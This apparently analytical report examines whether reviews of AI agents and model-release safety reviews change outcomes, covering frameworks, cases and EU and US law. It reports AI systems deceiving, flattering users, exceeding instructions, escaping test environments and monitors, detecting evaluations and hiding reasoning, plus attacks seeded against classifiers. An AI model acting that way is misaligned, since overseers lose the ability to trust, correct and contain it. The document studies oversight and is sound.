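In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Users must pursue their own goal while following a long, fast-moving record of plans, commands and messages. The paper cites research on experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Developers also become "cognitively distant from the code they must review", which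 makes even simple faults harder to find and fix. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers of agents add pauses at important moments, and that employers rotate reviewers and help them keep up their skills.

Much of this position paper's evidence on fading skills comes from other kinds of automation or from people's reports about themselves. The paper makes a good case that reviewers' abilities are at risk, but it doesn't measure how many more defects they miss. Its point about tests is particularly important when the agent writes both the code and the tests, because one misunderstanding can then affect both.

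Researchers who use passing tests to measure success can also miss defects. Anthropic's study of coding sessions found that users with at least intermediate knowledge of the task reached "verified success" in 28–33% of sessions, compared with 15% for novices. Knowledge evidently still helps people direct an agent. But the evidence for verified success included passing tests and the user's own confirmation, so the measure would miss a defect that neither the tests nor the user caught.

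A reviewer who looks only at the final product may also miss useful evidence from earlier in the work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. The error that led to failure typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

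An example from a simulated software company shows why single steps can be hard to judge. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A reviewer who saw only the message, addressed to Alex, would have had little reason to reject it.

Claude annotated the data for this study. The sample contains only failures, not runs in which somebody noticed the error and rescued the task, so the study can't show how often such checks succeed. Still, it suggests giving reviewers the contradictory evidence from the record along with the finished work.

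### How much review an agent needs

Reviewers could save time by checking only the cases in which the agent is likely to be wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) developed a method for estimating how much checking this takes. They applied it to a clinical audit, in which an agent reads a patient's record, answers a question such as whether the patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a scan, and states how confident it is. A rule then accepts the answer or sends the case to a clinician.

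Two of the 16 systems tested were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability with human help, the first needed clinicians to review 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. In 1,000 audits, clinicians would have to review 96 more cases for the slightly more accurate system.

The second system probably needed less review because its stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. If an agent is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, clinicians have to read many correct answers to find the wrong ones. A company that compared the two systems on accuracy alone could easily choose the one that needs a third more review.

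The method takes a model of the human reviewer as an input, so it can estimate how many cases clinicians need to read, but not whether they will still read them properly at the end of a long day. If they approved cases as readily as Anthropic's testers approved commands, the audit could miss its target even with the planned amount of review. The target is also modest, since at 76% reliability about one audit in four is wrong.

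### Recording which defects get through

Among the measures that Chan and colleagues propose for AI developers is an "oversight effectiveness retrospective". The company would calculate what share of its AI-generated code and analyses turned out to have defects, separately for each level of oversight. It would need to tag every output with the review it received and record any defect, including when it surfaced. With invented figures, the record for 3,000 code changes might look like this after six months:

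| Level of review | Changes | Defects found in review | Defects found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reading | 1,000 | 40 | 10 |
| Quick approval | 1,000 | 5 | 45 |
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 50 |

Careful readers caught 80% of the known defects, while people who approved quickly caught 10%. An ordinary approval log would show only that people had reviewed 2,000 of the changes. With these catch rates, the company could see that quick approval was close to useless and use the time to review fewer changes more carefully.

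Engineers would probably save careful reading for the riskiest changes, which would make careful reading look less effective than it is. To avoid this, the company could choose the level of review for low-risk changes at random. It should also give every change the same amount of time for defects to appear, though some defects never will.

If the share of defects rose while the company held the level of review constant, its agents' work would need more oversight. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight people achieve. They expect the retrospective to take the most effort of the oversight measures they recommend to companies. Tracking the time researchers spend on oversight would be easier but less informative.

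### AI systems as reviewers

Auto mode already hands the approval of actions to another AI. The coding tool Cursor has a similar feature, and Cursor reports that only about 7% of chats using it interrupt the user. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's test the classifier's catch rate stayed the same regardless of session length.

The classifier did less well on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and auto mode missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who reads the approval prompt knows what she meant to allow, which is information the classifier lacks. Anthropic accepts that for someone who checks every action carefully, switching to auto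 mode is "arguably a regression".

Outsiders can also test an AI reviewer with seeded faults. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, added synthetic attacks to records of real coding work and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then improved its classifier. On a second set that Apollo kept secret, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Because Anthropic had not seen the second set, this result made it much less likely that the company had only fixed the failures it knew about.

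An AI reviewer that can recognise a dangerous command may still be a poor judge of research. This matters more as agents do more research. By September 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the test kept only judgements they were highly confident in. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

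TASTE measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which research will succeed. A reader of the *TASTE* forum post also objected that neither the experts nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A model with more time and access to earlier research might do better, but a company would have to show this before using it as a reviewer, ideally by testing it on proposals whose results are already known.

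An AI reviewer can also fail in ways that tests designed for people might not reveal. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tests models' judgement in research and engineering, reports that many models change their answer when the order of two options is reversed. It therefore presents each question in both orders and counts an answer as correct only if the model is right both times. An AI reviewer may also miss the same errors as the agent it checks, especially if both use the same model, so a company should measure the reviewer's catch rate on the agent's real errors as well as on planted ones. The company should repeat the tests whenever it replaces either model, because the new pair may have a different catch rate.

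## Safety review before an AI model is released

Before releasing an AI model, the developer tests whether it could do serious harm, then decides whether to release it as planned, add safeguards, restrict it or hold it back. It is much harder to tell whether this review works than whether a reviewer of agents' commands does. A company can test the command reviewer thousands of times, but it releases only a few major models a year, and each differs from the last.

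Many developers publish their rules for deciding whether to release a model in a safety framework, which covers the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

### The steps of a release review

Suppose a developer plans to release a model to everyone on June 1. The safety review changes the outcome if it leads the developer to release a different model, add safeguards, give fewer people access, delay the release, or cancel it.

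The developer first tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. The tests can change the release plan only if they show what the model can do for a determined user. A tester who gives up at the first refusal learns little about what the model can do. Only seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared cover testing with that much effort.

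The developer then compares the results with thresholds in its framework. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools of 2021 did. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during the development of a model that reaches the next threshold, "Critical". A threshold changes the outcome if crossing it makes the company do something it would not otherwise have done.

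Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests and security measures that stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Safeguards work if they prevent harm that would otherwise occur. They are the easiest step to test, because the same people can attack the model with the filters on and off.

Somebody then has to approve the release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that it is often unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. The approval step changes the outcome if the approver refuses or demands changes that staff would not have made anyway. It may also change the outcome if staff fix problems beforehand because they expect a refusal.

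Finally, the developer publishes a safety report, often called a system card. The report usually appears with the model, so it can hardly affect that release unless knowing it will be published makes staff run a test they would otherwise have skipped. It can affect later releases if outsiders find a weakness in the tests and the developer corrects it.

### Testers' doubts about GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it days later because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the review.

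The review included automated tests, hands-on testing by experts, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's own guidelines discourage it. OpenAI gave the good test and trial results more weight than the experts' concerns and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

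The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed. OpenAI had begun rewarding the model in training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, which the company believes helped make it sycophantic. Thumbs-up ratings were also one of the measures OpenAI used in such trials, so a model trained to earn them could be expected to do well. The experts' opinion was valuable because it did not depend on the same ratings.

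OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version. The experts' testing had found a real problem but did not change what happened next, so the review was ceremonial in this case, even though the experts were paying attention. OpenAI's tests for misuse had more power because they could block a launch, while its tests for deception and made-up facts mostly served to track progress.

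OpenAI then promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trial looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to offer some models to volunteers before launch.

The case doesn't show that expert testers' doubts are usually right. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it doesn't report how often its testers had doubts about the others. If they had similar doubts about every update, their warning was weak evidence that this one had a problem.

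### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

A month later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company's framework requires these protections if a model reaches a capability threshold, or if Anthropic has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but it was still unsure about Claude Opus 4 at release.

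Under this rule, Anthropic responded to its uncertainty by adding protection. OpenAI, by contrast, launched the GPT-4o update unchanged even though its testers had doubts about it.

The new safeguards concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Classifiers check requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones, and Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around them. The company also uses more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. For example, two people must authorize access, and a limit on outgoing data makes such large files slow to copy, so security staff have time to notice a theft.

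It is less clear how much the tests of Claude Opus 4 contributed. Anthropic had started preparing the protections when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was its newest model, because it expected a later model to need them and wanted to practise using them first. It might therefore have introduced them at about the same time whatever the tests found. However, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relayed a TIME report that Claude Opus 4 triggered the protections after evaluators found that it might help novices build bioweapons. The framework probably made a difference even if the tests did not, because it gave Anthropic a reason to prepare.

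A visible consequence of a safety review doesn't show that the public is safer. Anthropic's tests suggested that its classifiers substantially reduce the success of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. But Anthropic can't measure the classifiers' effect on actual harm, because attacks with the weapons they are meant to guard against are so rare.

### A restricted release and a cancelled one

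OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 although its ability to carry out cyberattacks met the company's Critical threshold. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that a limited set of organizations got the model first and paying ChatGPT users got it within days. Companies often release products in stages, so this is only weak evidence that the review had an effect. OpenAI's plan to limit the most advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers before expanding access for defensive use is stronger evidence. The company also trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop unauthorized activity.

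The same month, OpenAI cancelled its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company's head of safety systems said the model showed high levels of deception. It also went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them. OpenAI probably gave up a good deal by cancelling the model. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

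In the clearest case of a release review changing an outcome, OpenAI canceled a planned release after finding a problem in testing. After the GPT-4o update, the company had promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and it seems to have kept that promise.

In July, however, OpenAI had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. If GPT-6.1 Astra had caused another incident so soon, the company would have faced far more blame than usual, so it might have made the same decision even if it cared only about its reputation. The review may therefore have less effect when the public is paying less attention.

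Nobody can tell whether cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra prevented serious harm or stopped a model that would have caused little harm, because a model's effects after release can be observed only if it is released. This is an example of the selective labels problem.

### When the developer interprets its own rule

A review can also lose its effect if the developer decides that a rule doesn't apply. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, although it normally published one with a new model. It told reporters that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. By OpenAI's account, GPT-4.1 did better than some of the company's existing models on certain tests, particularly programming tests.

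OpenAI's reply may be reasonable. A model that adds no new danger needs less testing, and requiring a full report for every small change would waste staff time. But OpenAI also decided which models count as frontier models. Unless it defines the term before it knows a model's test results, outsiders can't tell whether it exempted a model for a good reason or for convenience.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a dangerous limit. Its reviewers call this a "moving goalpost". Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. One argument for that condition is that a careful company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But under the condition, a test result, however bad, can no longer trigger a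 pause by itself.

Stelling and colleagues warn that if every company measures its risk against its competitors, standards could fall across the industry. They also found that some frameworks had become weaker without a clear justification. Developers need to revise their rules because the technology changes so fast. But unless they record each change and the reason for it, a revision that reflects new knowledge looks the same as one that makes the next release easier.

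### What outside assessments measure

Stelling and colleagues assessed all twelve frameworks in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored every company on each criterion and supported each score with quotations from the company's framework. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The companies could improve a great deal by copying one another, since a company that adopted the best practices from all twelve frameworks would score 54%.

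The frameworks did especially badly on independent oversight. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe", so the company has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold.

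This assessment measures documents, and the paper acknowledges that a written commitment may not match practice. A company could score well while ignoring its framework, or score badly even though its staff are careful. The scores also depend on the assessors' idea of good practice. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped develop the framework they took the criteria from, and some practices from nuclear power may not suit AI. The assessment is still useful because it shows what a company has committed to, and a company can be held only to commitments it has made.

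The index published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers more than documents. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material up to June 3 and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

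| Part of the index | What it mainly examines | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Written commitments | B− | C+ | C |
| Risk assessment | Tests that the company carried out | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, incidents and some company policies | B− | C | C |

The index's section on current harms comes closest to measuring effects, but its benchmarks don't show how much the release review improved a model's behavior. A company could have a well-behaved model despite a useless review, or a very dangerous model whose review removed its worst faults. The index also gives companies credit for some things that have little to do with reviews, such as answering its survey and endorsing a public statement on superintelligence.

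The third assessment examined one safety case in depth. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had published this one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. To do this, a model would need both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human, according to DeepMind, whose tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

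*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers examined this safety case for about a day a week over three months. They checked the logic of each step, looked for evidence against it and worked out other ways in which the model could cause harm. They found the argument unusually explicit and praised DeepMind for publishing its tests, but objected that severe harm doesn't always require stealth. One bad change got past ordinary checks in 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012, when a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

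CrowdStrike is a good counterexample. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because the reviewers define severe harm as losses above $1 billion or large numbers of casualties, and Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. Both cases were accidents, so they show how much damage one change can do, but not how easily someone could make such a change on purpose. DeepMind had offered little evidence on that question either. The safety case relies on the claim that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm, and the reviewers found only a short paragraph supporting it.

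The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research. If it was only research, it had no effect on the release, however good it was. The reviewers therefore assessed only the quality of the safety case's argument. None of the three assessments compares what a developer released with what it would have released without its safety review.

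### Whether reviewers can object

The testers of GPT-4o were at least free to express their doubts. A review is much weaker if employees expect to suffer for raising doubts, and a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 made this a serious concern.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not explain in detail what the researchers had done.

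The researchers deny misconduct. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they addressed the letter to OpenAI's safety committees and wrote that the company's statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

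The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a system safer. But the effect on future reviews depends less on the company's reasons than on what the remaining staff believe. If they think a frank conversation with an outside evaluator could get them fired, some will say less, even if the dismissals were fair. OpenAI could investigate this with an anonymous survey, or by comparing how many concerns staff raised before and after October. A drop would not be conclusive, since there might also be fewer problems to report.

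David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned at about the same time. In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little time for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wants AI companies to have several independent layers of protection against human error, as nuclear plants and busy airports do, and thinks new rules alone will not be enough. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

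Robinson also criticised OpenAI's habit of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Early use of the GPT-4o update exposed a fault that the review had missed, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within three days. Withdrawing a model would not, however, undo the damage from a successful attack on a power grid.

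Robinson led the writing of the reports, so he was well placed to see how the reviews worked. But his essay is one former employee's judgement, and OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a week before the essay appeared. A company can be too hurried in general and still stop a model when tests produce alarming results.

### When a model suspects a test

Reviewers who are completely free to object still need tests that show how the model will behave after release. A model that can detect a test may behave better during it, just as airport screeners performed better when they could tell that officials were testing them.

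Suppose, with invented figures, that a safe model passes a test 98% of the time and a dangerous one passes 40% of the time if it doesn't suspect a test. A developer who initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous can raise its estimate that the model is safe to 71% after a pass. Now suppose that the dangerous model recognises the test nine times in ten and always behaves well when it does. It then passes 94% of the time:

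0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 40% = 94%

After a pass, the developer should raise its estimate only from 50% to 51%.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The report also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技.

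A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would have otherwise. But if it shows suspicion in 96% of test scenarios, the developer has very few cases without suspicion to compare. In 500 scenarios, there would be only about 20. If the model behaved well in all 500, the developer could normally rule out a failure rate above 0.6% with 95% confidence. Using only the 20 cases without suspicion, the developer could rule out only rates above about 14%.

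Even those 20 cases may be less reliable than they look, because a model can suspect it is being tested without writing this down. The institute found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models it had tested was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models do this without instructions.

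Developers can watch for bad behaviour after release, but that is also getting harder. In the institute's least protected simulated environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. Researchers had switched off the model's safeguards, and the monitor could see the model's actions but not its written reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they expected.

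OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a good example of a published report that includes guidance on how far to trust it. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the card to note that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The company advised readers to consider the results together with its findings on test awareness.

### How well the three explanations fit

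Ineffective reviews elsewhere lasted because nobody made the right comparison, the reviews protected the people who ran them, and skilled staff defended their roles in them.

The missing comparison helps explain why ineffective steps persist in release reviews, at least in reviews for dangerous capabilities. Developers release few models, can't observe the effects of models they withhold, and rarely publish the plans they made before testing. The explanation fits reviews of everyday behaviour less well. Millions of people use ChatGPT, so OpenAI could learn within a weekend that its review had missed sycophancy.

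Developers may keep ineffective review steps because the steps protect them from blame, but the public evidence can't show how much this matters. After an accident, a developer could point to its framework and system card as proof that it had acted responsibly. Vague thresholds help because outsiders can hardly prove that the company broke them, though developers may also write vaguely because they don't yet know where the danger lies. Fear of blame can also make a review stronger, because an executive who overrules a written warning loses much of that protection if the model then causes harm. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI's leaders lose their power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, but recording each time they use it might restrain them almost as much.

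There is little sign that professional pride keeps useless reviews going at AI developers. The product managers at the pharmaceutical company valued a meeting that gave them influence, whereas Robinson gave up his position and said the process was not careful enough. The GPT-4o testers had noticed a real problem, but the company discounted their judgement. Safety staff may still overrate their own tests, and those who leave or complain publicly may not be typical of those who stay.

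Competition probably weakens these reviews more than pride does. It accounts for the rush Robinson describes and for pledges that depend on what other companies do. Payment played a similar part in breast screening.

### Records that would settle the question

A developer could largely tell whether a safety review changes a release by keeping a few records. Before the review, it should write down which version of the model it intends to release, when, to whom and with which safeguards. Afterwards, it should record every difference from that plan and the finding that caused it. With such records, Anthropic could show whether the tests of Claude Opus 4 led to the stricter protections or whether it would have added them anyway.

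Testers should also record their doubts before they see the results of any user trial. With invented figures, a developer that released 40 small updates over two years might find the following:

| Testers' opinion before launch | Updates released | Updates later withdrawn or urgently corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts | 10 | 4 |
| No doubts | 30 | 2 |

The testers' doubts would be valuable, since 40% of the updates they doubted went wrong, compared with 7% of the others. The testers would have flagged four of the six bad updates. But blocking every update they doubted would also have stopped six good ones, so the company might do better to investigate each doubt than to treat it as a veto. If it did block some updates, it could still learn how they behaved by offering them to volunteers first, as OpenAI plans to do in some cases. It should do this only where the possible harm is small and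 reversible.

To test whether a review catches dangerous capabilities, the developer needs to plant known faults. One team could deliberately train a model to have a dangerous ability or a hidden tendency to deceive, keep it isolated, and send it through the review among ordinary models without telling the reviewers which it was. This would measure how often the reviewers catch the planted model and how often they raise false alarms about ordinary ones. For every test, the developer should also record how often the model showed signs of suspecting it was being tested, and report the results with and without those signs separately.

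The last record is a dated history of changes to the rules, with the reason for each change and the test results the company had at the time. Anyone reading it could see whether the company raised a threshold before or after one of its models crossed it.

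## What regulators can ask for

An AI developer has little reason to keep records that might show that its safety review changes nothing. A regulator can require such records, but regulators more often ask for documents that take little work to write or check. Suppose a regulator asks a lender how it checks its software's loan decisions. A lawyer can write a policy in a week, and an official can confirm in an hour that it covers every required topic. To show that the loan officer who reviews the decisions prevents defaults, the lender would have to exempt a random half of its small loans from her review and wait to see who repays. The regulator would then need a statistician to check the result.

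A lender can write a good review policy just as easily when its reviewing officer catches nothing, so a regulator who collects good policies from 50 lenders learns very little about which of them have a working review. A high catch rate on faults that someone else planted is better evidence, because a lender with an ineffective review would find it much harder to produce.

A published promise is still useful because it gives employees, journalists and courts something to compare with a company's conduct. But regulators and judges may start to accept the promise in place of the conduct.

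### How paperwork comes to count as compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied this danger in employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but said little about what an employer had to do to comply. Employers responded with written policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which lawyers and personnel managers recommended to one another. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues analysed federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether the structures worked. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organizations a law regulates help determine what counts as obeying it.

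In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer can defend itself against some harassment claims by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the complaints procedure. An employee who avoids the procedure because she thinks it is useless may therefore lose her case, even though the law is meant to protect her.

Court opinions can't show how much discrimination the policies and offices prevented. Some of these measures surely helped, but a judge who sees only a written policy can't tell whether it did.

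AI law is developing in a similar way. Safety frameworks began as voluntary company documents, and several laws now require them. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared frontier AI rules in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that the most demanding US state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Copying industry practice makes some sense, since developers know more than legislators about testing models, but as a result the companies' own idea of a good review has become much of the legal standard.

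### Laws that require a person to review the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. One exception is when the person has given explicit consent. In that case, Article 22 still requires a procedure that lets her ask for a human to intervene, give her side and contest the decision.

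An organization might try to avoid the rule by having somebody approve every decision. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidance that the person must have the authority and competence to change the result, and that a token gesture isn't enough. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. How far reviewers depart from a system's output therefore matters in law, although a lender could still try to satisfy a court by overriding a few scores for no good reason.

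Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used for hiring, credit and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much), disregard the system's output and stop it. Another article requires organizations that use these systems to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

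Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. In 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed amendments that delay it until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

These rules would give reviewers much of what they need, but the Act doesn't limit how many cases a person may review in an hour. It also doesn't specify how to prove that oversight is effective. A provider might offer a training course and an override button as evidence, though these show only that reviewers are able to correct errors.

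*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) sets a higher standard. The paper, by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, calls oversight "meaningful" if it improves the system's decisions and is more than a formality, and "effective" if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. That is very close to the definition of a working review. But the paper offers no legal interpretation, so an organization could fall short of both definitions without breaking the law.

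Much of the paper is about assumptions that lead people to expect too much from oversight. One is that a decision isn't automated if a person makes the final choice. In 2017 police in Durham, England, began using software that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers still made the decisions, but they often followed the software. The EDPS recommends that organizations presume a decision is automated when reviewers rely heavily on the system's advice. This rule is useful because the organization then has to show that its reviewers make a difference.

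Another assumption is that reviewers have the authority to intervene. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. A regulator could have found this weakness in advance by asking what the group was allowed to stop.

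The paper also cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience. A legal requirement for competent reviewers would probably not have prevented this. The paper's example of the Boeing 737 MAX is less convincing. It attributes two crashes partly to overreliance on automation, but the pilots in the first crash lacked information more than scepticism, because Boeing had not told them about the system that was pushing the nose down.

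### Should the law require a trial?

While the AI Act was still a proposal, an article in The Parliament Magazine argued that it should require randomized trials of human oversight. Each provider of a high-risk system would have to test whether people can use the system's good advice and reject its bad advice. The article also argued that if a system showed biases that its reviewers could not correct, nobody should use it in that form. In the author's experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

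Lawmakers did not adopt the idea, which resembles Green's proposal for government algorithms. The cost of such trials would vary widely. A company that sells the same hiring software to 2,000 employers could spread the cost of one trial across them, while a town that builds its own benefits software might spend more on the trial than on the software. A reasonable compromise would be to require trials only for widely sold systems and to require everyone who uses a high-risk system at scale to use seeded faults.

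### What AI developers already have to show

California's SB 53 mainly requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 and then removed it. The final law only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act lost a similar requirement before the governor signed it.

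Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, including its requirements on their frameworks. These audits could expose a developer that ignores its own rules. Means–ends decoupling would still be possible, because a developer with weak rules can pass every audit without making anyone safer.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The procedure is fairly demanding. Signatories write a framework, assess the risks of their most capable models and decide whether those risks are acceptable before going ahead. They also commit to having qualified independent evaluators test these models, with exceptions such as when they can't find any.

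### Three proposals in Congress

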